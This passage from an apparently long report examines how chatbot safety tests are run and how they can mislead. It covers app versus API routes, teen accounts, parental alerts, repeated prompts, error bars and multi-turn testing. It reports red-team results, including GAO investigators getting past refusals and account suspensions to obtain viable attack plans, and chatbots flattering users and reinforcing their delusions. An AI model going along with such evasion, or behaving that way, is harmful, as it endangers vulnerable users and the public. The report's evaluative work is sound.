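API users can also change the temperature. If the model gives candidate token $i$ a score of $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A lower temperature makes the model more likely to pick the highest-scoring token, by an amount that depends on how close the scores are. If there are two candidates and their scores differ by 5, the model picks the higher-scoring one 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and practically always at 0.5. If the scores differ by 0.4, it picks the higher-scoring one 60% of the time at 1 and 69% at 0.5.

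Wang and colleagues tested four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 on the social bias benchmark and the sentence-completion puzzles. They also varied a setting that restricts the model to its most likely tokens. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, and the largest difference between settings for any model was 1.6 points.

This is good evidence that temperature doesn't explain the gap on those benchmarks, but weaker evidence about safety tests. The models gave the same answer to most questions almost every time, so there was little randomness for temperature to change. Temperature could matter more for a risky question that a chatbot refuses about half the time.

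The amount of reasoning had a slightly larger effect. GPT 5.4 scored 92.1% on the sentence-completion puzzles at the lowest reasoning setting and 94.4% at the highest, the only significant difference among eight comparisons. Turning reasoning off seems to have mattered more, since the model then scored only about 86% on the same benchmark. A test run through the API may therefore give a misleading result, even with the right model, if its reasoning setting differs from the app's.

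### What remains hidden

Wang and colleagues could not confirm the model version, see how the companies' servers ran the models, or tell whether a filter changed an answer before it reached the screen.

The team also couldn't see all of the routing. Companies sometimes give a new feature to only some users so they can compare the groups, and an outsider can't tell which group a test account is in. The team spread its runs over several accounts and found no significant differences. The choice of account is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect, but the team can't rule out an effect common to every account it opened. Only the company can switch off one layer of the app at a time and see what changes.

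### Accounts registered to teenagers

Outsiders can change the age on the account. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, as a collection of prompts, classifiers, settings and changes to the interface. These apply when the account holder is, or seems to be, between 13 and 17 years old. The teen version is not a separate app or model. One setting reduces sensitive content, and the teenager can't turn it off. A parent with a linked account can change others, including quiet hours, voice mode, image generation and saved memories, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Two teenagers asking the same question may therefore be using differently configured products.

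A tester who only tells the chatbot that the user is 13 may not reach the teen version. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from signals such as the stated age, the topics of conversation and the times of use. But the institute's test accounts, which were registered as adults, never switched to the teen version over many days, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

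The age on an account affects which children a test represents. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that ChatGPT required users to be at least 13 but didn't verify their ages. Results from accounts with a teenager's date of birth are weak evidence of what happens to a 12-year-old who signed up as an adult. A more realistic test for that child would use an adult account on which the user talks like a child.

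The timing of a test also matters. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, a November 2025 evaluation by Zhu for the Family Online Safety Institute, used a simulated teen account and raised concerns about delayed enforcement and risky content. If new settings take time to work, a test that starts as soon as the accounts are linked may measure the product before they take effect.

#### Before and after the teen version

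The Youth AI Safety Institute treated the August launch as a natural experiment. It had run its full set of teen tests on ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts had the new features and sent the same prompts from the same kinds of account. Comparing the two sets of results is a better way to judge the teen version than testing only after the launch, because the earlier results show what ChatGPT would do without it.

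ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections failed and some got worse. After the launch, it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought were needed for a user's mental health. It also fell short of the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

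News reports described the same findings quite differently. ABC News' headline was *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), while NPR's headline for Chatterjee's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) was that most of the safeguards don't work.

Differences between the before and after results may partly reflect changes OpenAI made to the underlying model or its filters in the same weeks, rather than the teen version alone. Testing adult accounts with the same prompts on both occasions would help to separate these effects, because a general update would probably affect adult accounts too.

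The institute's overall rating is a less reliable guide to change than its repeated prompts. In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky write that the institute rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall the year before. The downgrade to "Unacceptable Risk" could reflect new questions or higher expectations as well as worse answers.

#### The same questions in four countries

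In October 2026, another group tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. Brinsa's November blog article, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, identifies the group as the Center for Countering Digital Harm. It was called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until it changed its name in 2026. The 41% and 82% figures that the group published that month come from its report *Safety Not Found*.

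The researchers set up one account with a 13-year-old's birth date in each country. They linked each account to a parent's account and waited at least a day. From October 13 to 16, they asked the free version of ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each of the four accounts, starting a new conversation for each question. Ten questions were about suicide and self-harm, ten about eating disorders and ten about substance abuse.

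They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. This included half of the answers on eating disorders (about 20 of 40), which leaves about 29 of 80 (36%) for the other two subjects. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that an answer counted as harmful if it contained information that could enable the behaviour, even if ChatGPT included a warning or details of a crisis service.

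These answers came from the product that free users with a teenager's account would have had at the time, so OpenAI could not repeat its 2025 objection that the researchers had bypassed the app's safeguards by using the API. According to Brinsa, OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the group does not apply its method consistently across AI products. That is a fair objection to any claim that ChatGPT is worse than its competitors, but it is irrelevant to whether the 49 answers were harmful.

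However, the test can't show whether the teen version helped, because all four accounts that received the questions belonged to supposed 13-year-olds. If the chatbot had given harmful answers to 60% of the same questions on an adult account, the teen version's 41% would look like a large but insufficient improvement. A rate of 41% on both would suggest that the teen version made no difference on these topics.

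OpenAI temporarily paused the Irish account during a later round of follow-up questions, and the researchers counted the attempts they could not finish as safe. A test that sends isolated API requests would normally miss this kind of protection, which depends on what one user does over many conversations.

### Parental alerts

The October test produced three alerts to parents, all about suicide and self-harm. The Irish parent account received two and the UK account one. In each country, the first alert came within 15 minutes of the first questions on the subject. The American and Canadian accounts received none, although the researchers checked them for at least five days after the test.

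One account per country is too few to conclude that the alerts work in Europe and not in North America. If chance alone decided which two of the four accounts got an alert, both would be on the same side of the Atlantic one time in three. Brinsa explains that after the system flags a conversation, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact a parent, so the outcome may also depend on who reviewed it. Researchers would need several accounts in each country to tell a difference in policy from luck.

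Newsroom America reports the group's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is right if each question counts as a case, since there were three alerts for 120 questions and their follow-ups. But half of the parents received a warning, so the failure rate is much lower when counted by family.

The same difficulty arises with Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which covers the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment. A parent doesn't need a separate alert for every message, so even a perfect system would send few alerts per prompt. It would be much more useful to know what share of teenagers in danger have parents who are alerted, and how soon.

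The institute's results are still poor by that standard. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, not for new ones. The institute suggests that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK.

CCDH's result complicates the institute's explanation. Two of its accounts triggered an alert within minutes, apparently without a long history, so a long history can't be necessary in every case. OpenAI might have changed the system between the two tests, or CCDH's questions might have contained clearer signs of danger. The alerts might also be unreliable, so that a few new accounts trigger them and most do not.

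Some missing alerts may follow from OpenAI's own rules. In a July 2026 update to *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI extended the alerts to more situations and described them as deliberately narrow, excluding fiction, gaming and abstract questions, among other things. A tester who presents a dangerous request as a story might therefore trigger no alert. These exclusions can't explain the missing alerts about eating disorders, though, since OpenAI had announced alerts for that subject in August, and CCDH's four parents received none despite the harmful answers to the initial questions.

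### Language

Most of these tests were in English. The McGill audit also ran its attacks in French, and the election study that Gardner reported included Spanish versions of four questions about voting in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The seven products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of the Spanish questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

The questions had the same content in both languages, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that language changed the result. It doesn't show that Spanish speakers got more wrong information. Suppose one in six of the answers voters received was wrong in each language. Out of 100 questions, about 14 would then get a wrong answer in English and 11 in Spanish. A test that counted only wrong answers would make the Spanish service look better, although it helped fewer people and was no more accurate when it did answer.

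The result also may not apply to harmful content. A chatbot that declines more election questions in Spanish might decline more dangerous requests too. But its failure rate would rise if the company had done less safety training in Spanish or built filters that recognise danger less well in that language. To find out, researchers would have to translate the risky prompts, have native speakers check the translations, and report refusals separately from technical errors.

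Language can also affect an answer through the web pages a chatbot finds. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish, so a voter who wanted to check an answer would often have had to read the source in English.

### Search, memory and subscription

Web search makes a chatbot test harder to repeat, because the pages it finds can change even if the model doesn't. In Gardner's study, the products' sources shifted within a few weeks. Over the whole period they cited social media slightly more than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often. The sources also depended on the kind of question, with reference sites such as Wikipedia falling from 18% of citations to 4% when the researchers asked about attacks on candidates.

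Wang and colleagues excluded search from their comparison, so it can't show whether search makes a chatbot's answers better or worse. Search probably helps with questions about voting deadlines, but for a question about a dangerous drug, it might lead the chatbot to a poison control centre or to a forum that recommends doses.

A chatbot's memory of a user can also change its answers. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, which found that ChatGPT and Gemini could answer the same prompt differently in real users' sessions than when they had no information about the user. A chatbot that remembers a user's eating disorder might answer an ordinary question about calories more carefully. It might also leave out warnings if it has learned that the user dislikes them.

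Starting a new conversation for each question, as CCDH did in October, doesn't necessarily remove this influence. If an account has memory switched on, information from one conversation can carry over into the next. A question near the end of the list might then get a different answer than it would have on the first day.

The subscription can also matter, since a company may give free users a smaller model, as OpenAI did during the McGill audit. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which companies buy for their staff and few teenagers have. They caution that users on other plans may see different gaps.

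Alerts may also vary by subscription. Brinsa reports that the Youth AI Safety Institute received an alert about disordered eating on a paid account in September, while none of CCDH's four free accounts triggered one in October. But this was a single alert, and the accounts differed in other ways, probably including their history. A fair comparison would need matched free and paid accounts that sent the same messages on the same days.

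Switching off memory and tools reduces what can vary between runs, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use, in which someone returns to the same account for months and leaves most settings alone. With the institute's alerts, for example, a test limited to new accounts would have found none that worked. Researchers could run the same questions on new accounts and on accounts with several weeks of realistic conversations. The second version takes much longer to prepare, and another team could repeat it only if the researchers published the whole conversation history along with the questions.

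## Prompt wording, repeated runs and sample size

A chatbot can refuse a question once and answer it the next time, even if the account, settings and conversation history are the same. A test that asks each question once therefore records only one of the responses the chatbot might have given. Small changes in wording can also turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse.

### Why refusals vary

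The variation between repeated runs comes mainly from the random choice of tokens. The first few tokens matter most, because a model that opens with an apology will usually go on to refuse.

Suppose, to simplify, that a response has only two possible openings, one leading to a refusal and one to an answer. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses 60% of the time if the refusal's score is 0.4 higher than the answer's. If a small change of wording lowers the refusal's score by 0.8, the model refuses only 40% of the time. But if the refusal's score starts 5 higher than the answer's, the same change only reduces the refusal rate from 99.3% to 98.5%. Borderline questions are therefore much more sensitive to wording than clear-cut ones.

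A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the token with the highest score, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran the same prompts five times at this setting. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced the same text all five times for 73% of prompts, but Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

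### Repeating the same prompt

A change in an answer's wording between runs often doesn't affect whether the answer is safe. Larsen measured how often the level of compliance changed, using 876 harmful requests and four small open models. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, and a grader model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, 7.8% of requests received more than one label over the five runs at a temperature of 0, and 19.4% did at a temperature of 1. Over all 20 runs, the figure was between 18% and 28%, depending on the model.

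Some of these flips came from the grader, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers. Using only two labels also lowered the average over all 20 runs, from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

For Llama, a single answer matched the most common label for that request 92.5% of the time. The mismatches go in both directions and partly cancel out, so a test with one answer per request should get the overall failure rate wrong by less than 7.5 points. The result for any particular request is less reliable than the average.

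Temperature seems to affect the consistency of results more than their average. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found that the failure rate of one small Google model rose only from 5.5% at a temperature of 0 to 7.6% at 1. In Larsen's study, full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, possibly because the answers became less coherent.

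Consumer chatbots run much larger models than these, but their answers also vary. When Cantor and colleagues asked each suicide-related question 100 times, they got both direct and other answers for 53 of 150 combinations of question and chatbot in the apps, and for 25 of 150 through the API. ChatGPT's app gave a direct answer to a question about obtaining a type of sedative 49 times out of 100, so a test that asked it once would have had about an even chance of getting a direct answer. Some of the variation in the apps may come from switching between models rather than from random sampling.

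### Changing the wording

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks and prepared four other versions of each, including paraphrases and translations. They sent all five versions to five models at temperature 0.

The average failure rate varied little across the five wordings, from about 8% to 13%, and most of the statistically significant changes were improvements. But different requests failed in different wordings. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests were safe in the standard wording but unsafe in at least one other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests failed in the standard wording, and 27.8% failed in at least one of the five.

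Counting a request as unsafe if any of five answers is unsafe can only raise the unsafe rate, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether repetition alone would raise it. They sent the standard version five times to two of the models. None of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe, although 98% of one model's repeated answers were worded differently. Larsen did find that labels changed at a temperature of 0, but used smaller models, three labels and a less consistent grader. Zhou and colleagues also excluded rewordings that seemed to have changed the meaning, which made little difference.

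Rewording can also make a chatbot refuse harmless questions. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped into close paraphrases, and found that models often accepted one version and refused another. Their automatic check for similar meaning was fairly loose, so some of these pairs may have been different questions. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that changing a single word can affect whether small open models refuse, though the effects were modest.

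A benchmark's average score can stay nearly the same when its prompts are reworded, even if the list of prompts that fail changes considerably. In *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of how AI systems weigh safety against practical goals, paraphrasing the goals changed scores by at most 5 points. Those scores are averages, and Zhou and colleagues' averages were stable too, so the small difference doesn't rule out larger changes in which prompts fail.

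*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety score for GPT-5.2 of 91.6% on standard benchmarks and 54.3% on tests that used known attacks. This gap is far larger than any change ordinary paraphrasing made to the averages above, but it isn't purely an effect of wording because the scores came from separate evaluations.

### The chance of at least one failure

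A user who gets a refusal can simply ask again. If each try has the same chance $p$ of failure and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a chatbot fails with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of no failures in $k$ tries is $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one is $1-(1-p)^k$. With a failure rate of 5% and 20 tries, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

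*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how quickly the chance of a failure can add up over repeated tries. Researchers sent a model 50 undisguised harmful requests, 100 times each. Under the strictest of three scoring methods, the model failed at least once on half of the requests. Under the loosest, which counted any answer without a recognised refusal phrase as a failure, it failed at least once on all of them. A failure rate of only 0.7% per try would give the model an even chance of failing at least once in 100 tries.

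The formula applies to a single prompt, and using it with an average over many prompts can be badly misleading. If the average failure rate is 5%, every prompt might fail 5% of the time, in which case about 64% of prompts would fail at least once in 20 tries. Or 5% of prompts might always fail and the rest never, in which case only 5% would fail no matter how many times each was tried.

Real results usually lie between two extremes, one where every prompt is equally likely to fail and one where some prompts always fail and the rest never do. Broadwater ran about 225 prompts three times each on four models and found an average failure rate of 14.4%. If every prompt had been equally likely to fail, about 63% of the combinations of prompt and model would have had no failures in three tries. The actual figure was 82%, because the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

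Broadwater also writes that failure probabilities rise with more repeats before settling after about 20 to 50, which is true of the share of prompts that fail at least once. The average failure rate has no general tendency to rise with more repeats. A test with one run per prompt gives a noisy estimate of that average, as likely to be too high as too low.

The tries also may not be independent. If the user repeats a question in the same conversation, the earlier refusal becomes part of the model's input and can change the odds. The formula fits best when the user starts a new conversation each time or when many different users ask the same question once.

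### What no failures can show

The same reasoning gives a limit on how safe a chatbot must be if a test finds no failures. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

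In *Fake Friend*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), ChatGPT never failed on 24 of the prompts in 20 API tries each. By the rule of three, its true failure rate on each of those prompts could still be as high as about 15%. With 100 tries per question, as in the study by Cantor and colleagues, the upper limit after no failures is about 3%. If 1,000 people asked a question with a 3% failure rate, about 30 would get a bad answer.

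A tester needs about 300 tries without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1% for a prompt, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. Zhou and colleagues found no flips among the 370 requests they checked, so by the same rule the share of similar requests that flip within five repeats could still be as high as about 0.8%. They report a limit of 1.0% because they used a two-sided confidence interval.

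### The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o

CCDH's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o had plenty of failures (63 and 52 out of 120), but the difference between the models was small. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives this difference and 95% confidence interval:

$$0.525-0.433 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.525\times0.475}{120}+\frac{0.433\times0.567}{120}} = 0.092 \pm 0.126$$

The difference is about 9 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to +22, so GPT-5 could be much worse than GPT-4o on prompts like these, or slightly better.

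This calculation doesn't account for the fact that CCDH sent both models the same prompts. Some prompts are likely to cause trouble for any chatbot, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes that shared difficulty. Only prompts to which exactly one model gave a harmful answer help show which model is worse. A Guardian article, reposted by the patient-safety website pslhub, describes two prompts to which GPT-5 gave a harmful answer and GPT-4o didn't. A proper test requires the number of prompts to which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer and the number to which only GPT-4o did.

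Based on the totals alone, the models could have disagreed on as few as 11 prompts or as many as 115. If they disagreed on 25, GPT-5 would have done worse on 18 and better on 7. The interval would run from about +1 to +17 points, and the difference would just reach significance at the usual 5% level in an exact test. If they disagreed on 41, GPT-5 would have done worse on 26 and better on 15. The interval would run from about −1 to +19 points, and the difference would not be significant. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the expected number of disagreements would be about 60.

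Comparing each request's result before and after rewording can give a more precise estimate than comparing only the totals. One of Zhou and colleagues' rewordings raised GPT-4o mini's failures from 28 to 50 out of 370 requests. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives an increase of 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1.5 to 10.3. Pairing the results by request narrows the interval to between 3.3 and 8.6, because 24 requests changed from safe to unsafe and only 2 changed the other way.

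Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever two models answer the same questions, and gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. By that formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one CCDH observed would require about 460 prompts if the models' failures were unrelated, or about 300 if the models disagreed on only a third of prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to more than two models.

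### Why 3,000 answers are not 3,000 questions

It would be easier to repeat the existing prompts than to write hundreds of new ones, but repeats can't replace new prompts. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. With $n$ prompts and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

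Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-prompt variance, which measures how much the prompts' true failure rates differ. The within-prompt variance, $\sigma_w^2$, measures how much answers to the same prompt vary. It is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all prompts, where $p$ is a prompt's true failure rate. Running each prompt more times reduces only the second term, while adding more prompts reduces both.

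In the counts published by Cantor and colleagues, ChatGPT's app gave direct answers 62.5% of the time over 30 questions. Based on these counts, the between-prompt variance is about 0.180 and the within-prompt variance is about 0.060. The table shows how precise the average would be for different numbers of prompts and runs, assuming that new prompts vary as much as the existing ones. The standard error is the square root of the variance of that average, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

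| Prompts | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 8.9 points | ±17.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 7.9 points | ±15.4 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 7.8 points | ±15.2 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.8 points | ±5.5 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.9 points | ±1.8 |

Running the same 30 prompts 100 times instead of once barely improves the estimate. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error would still be about 7.7 points. Running 300 different prompts once each takes a tenth as many answers as running 30 prompts 100 times, and gives a margin of error about a third as wide.

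Treating the 3,000 answers from 30 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which would be correct only if each answer came from a different prompt. For estimating the average over a wider population of questions, the answers are about as informative as 40 different questions asked once each.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's models with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Each chatbot was given the same 30 questions, with 100 runs of each question. On the six riskiest questions, GPT-5.1 gave direct answers 13.67% of the time, and the paper reports the difference from Ash as highly significant ($p<0.001$). But 81 of GPT-5.1's 82 direct answers were to one question, so the result is strong evidence that the two chatbots treat that question differently and weak evidence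 about very risky questions in general.

New prompts also have to be substantially different from one another. Three of Cantor and colleagues' six riskiest questions are identical except for the method they name, so they probably provide less information than three independent questions would. Five paraphrases of one request have the same problem. Miller recommends grouping related questions when calculating the standard error, and found that this tripled the standard error for one reading-comprehension benchmark. Adding prompts also doesn't help if they all come from the same unrepresentative source.

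Repeated runs help more when a tester cares only about a fixed list of questions. Differences between prompts then add no sampling error, because the tester isn't estimating results for a wider population of questions. For ChatGPT's app, the standard error for the 30 questions would be about 4.5 points with one run of each and 0.4 points with 100 runs of each.

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its February 2026 publication AI 800-3 and argues that they need different estimates of uncertainty. ExecutiveGov explains that "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is performance across a broader population of similar questions. A company checking whether an update has changed its chatbot's answers to a fixed list of questions may need only benchmark accuracy. Anyone making a claim about how a chatbot handles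 suicide-related questions in general needs to estimate generalized accuracy.

Repeats are also essential for finding rare failures, and they reduce variance more when many of the prompts are borderline. In one of Miller's examples, the prompts' true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a second run reduces the variance by a third. For ChatGPT's app, a second run would reduce it by only an eighth, because many questions got the same kind of answer every time.

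A tester might instead set the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between answers to the same prompt. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature, because it can change the average result as well as that variation. As a simplified example, suppose a model can open its reply in only two ways, one leading to an answer and the other to a refusal. If it answers a dangerous question 40% of the time at its normal temperature, it would refuse every time at 0.

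## Single questions and long conversations

Asking a question many times in fresh conversations shows how often a chatbot answers it badly. In ordinary use, though, people reply to what the chatbot writes, and each new answer depends on the conversation so far. Someone who gets a refusal may insist, and someone who gets encouragement may go further than they had planned. A test has to include some of this back-and-forth to find the failures it causes.

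### Four ways to run a test

The simplest way to test how a chatbot treats a teenager who is dieting dangerously is to send one message, such as a request for an extreme diet, and score the reply. This takes little enough effort that testers can use thousands of prompts, and every chatbot gets the same input. But the test can't show whether a chatbot that refuses at first would give in when the teenager insists, or whether it would miss an eating disorder suggested by ten questions about food that each seem harmless.

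With a fixed script, the tester writes several messages in advance and sends them in order, whatever the chatbot replies. The tester might begin with healthy eating, mention skipped meals in the third message and ask for the extreme diet in the fifth. This can show whether the chatbot connects the messages, and another team can repeat the test a year later. However, because the messages can't change, the conversation soon stops resembling a real one. For example, if the chatbot asks whether the teenager has seen a doctor, the next message won't answer the question.

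A human tester can respond to each answer and follow up on anything promising, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) did in the app half of *Fake Friend*. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people got past chatbots' safeguards through conversation more than 70% of the time. On the same benchmark, automated single messages succeeded less than 10% of the time against strong defences. The gap reflects the testers' skill as well as the value of conversation. Human testing is slow and hard to repeat, and a tester may find no failures because they lack skill or patience.

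To simulate a user, the researcher gives a model a description of a person and sometimes a goal. The model then reads each of the chatbot's answers and writes the next message. The simulated user can adapt to the answers and hold hundreds of conversations, as in the McGill audit. But it may not behave as a real person would, and changing its instructions can change the result.

### Twenty turns with ChatGPT

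Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used a simulated user to study how a chatbot may gradually draw someone into delusions or conspiracy theories, a danger that single questions can barely reveal. They took 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing automated test. Five seem to come from a user entering mania or psychosis, five concern conspiracy theories, and four concern more open-ended subjects such as AI consciousness.

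Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, played the user. The team ran each opening with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the app and the API, for 20 turns (a turn is one message and one reply). This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 answers. In the app, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand. They used new paid accounts and temporary chats so one conversation could not influence the next. For the API, the team chose two model names that OpenAI offers for developers who want the models used in ChatGPT. The app and API models therefore matched more closely than in the McGill audit, although only OpenAI could confirm that the match was exact.

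Two research assistants and GPT-5 each scored every answer. They looked for four negative behaviours: sycophancy, raising the emotional stakes, reinforcing a delusion and giving harmful advice. The positive behaviours were pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer topic and referring the user to outside help. Each instance received a strength from 1 to 3, and one answer could contain several instances. If $s_{t,c}$ is the total strength of a behaviour in answer $t$ of conversation $c$, its mean intensity is

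$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{14}\sum_{c=1}^{14}\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}s_{t,c}$$

The table gives the totals for the negative and positive behaviours, based on the two research assistants' scores.

| Version and route | Negative intensity per answer | Positive intensity per answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, app | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 | 3.22 |

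ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the app, and about an eighth as much positive behaviour. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences, even with only 14 conversations per route. Treating the two sets of conversations as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 9.2 for the difference in negative behaviour.

For ChatGPT-5, the app scored slightly worse than the API, but both differences were within the margin of error. The difference was 0.31 for negative behaviour, with a margin of about 1.5, and 1.83 for positive behaviour, with a margin of about 2.0. The app's clear advantage over the API therefore seems to have disappeared with ChatGPT-5. The API result also applies only to the time of the test, since a test under the same model name two months earlier gave a very different result.

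The access route also affects how much progress OpenAI seems to have made. Between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, negative behaviour fell by 85% through the API and by 69% in the app, so someone who tested only the API would have overestimated the improvement for app users.

Routing may be one reason ChatGPT-4o did better in the app. OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that this happened through the API. If it happened in their app tests, some of the answers they scored as ChatGPT-4o's came from another model.

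Kirgis and colleagues stress that ChatGPT-5 was far from harmless and still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn in the app. That slightly overstates the frequency, because the average score of 0.78 counts a strong instance three times. The actual average was between 0.26 and 0.78 instances per answer.

#### When the chatbot offered help

In the app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally, with mean intensities of 0.81 and 0.85, but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o's referrals started high, peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's started low and rose until near the end. A test of first answers would have made ChatGPT-4o look more helpful, and an average over 20 turns would have made the two look about the same.

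Kirgis and colleagues consider ChatGPT-5's pattern better because a user whose delusions are growing needs more help as the conversation goes on. This seems right for the conversations they studied, but early referrals would better serve someone who describes an emergency in the first message and leaves after two answers.

The negative behaviours also changed over time. In the app, the two versions reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree for the first few turns, and a large difference appeared only in the second half. ChatGPT-4o initially showed both behaviours much less in the app than through the API, but there was little difference after the fifteenth turn. In one conversation, a research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help in the first five turns and began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. Each point on these curves averages only 14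 conversations, so the general direction is more reliable than the exact turn of any peak.

The results also varied by subject. In the ChatGPT-4o app, negative behaviour outweighed positive behaviour in all five conversations about conspiracy theories, but positive behaviour outweighed negative in three of the five with signs of mania or psychosis. A test that used only the mania and psychosis openings would have made the chatbot look better.

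### The US government's covert tests

The users in that study were vulnerable and had no harmful aim. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok respond to a user who sets out to get dangerous information. Its investigators did not tell the companies about the tests. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, reports that all four chatbots produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

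According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, an attack with an explosive device or an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot's safeguards activated, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators then got around the safeguards with techniques GAO describes as common. They used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, to check that the attack plans were feasible.

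A test that stopped at the refusals would have passed all four chatbots. Even a count of every answer could be misleading. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh recalls one company saying that, of more than 300 of the agency's prompts, a third received harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful.

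Those thirds account for every answer and include no harmful ones, yet GAO got the information it wanted. The company may have been rounding, or the information may have been spread over several answers that each looked harmless. By the company's count, the failure rate per answer would be close to zero, but GAO succeeded in its one attempt. The outcome of the whole attempt matters more to someone planning an attack than the rate per answer.

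GAO tested each chatbot only once, so its results can't show how often each one would fail. Even a chatbot that gave way in only 5% of such attempts could have failed its one test. The four failures together are more informative. If each chatbot had a 47% chance of failing, all four would fail only about 5% of the time, so the overall failure rate for these chatbots and scenarios was probably about half or higher.

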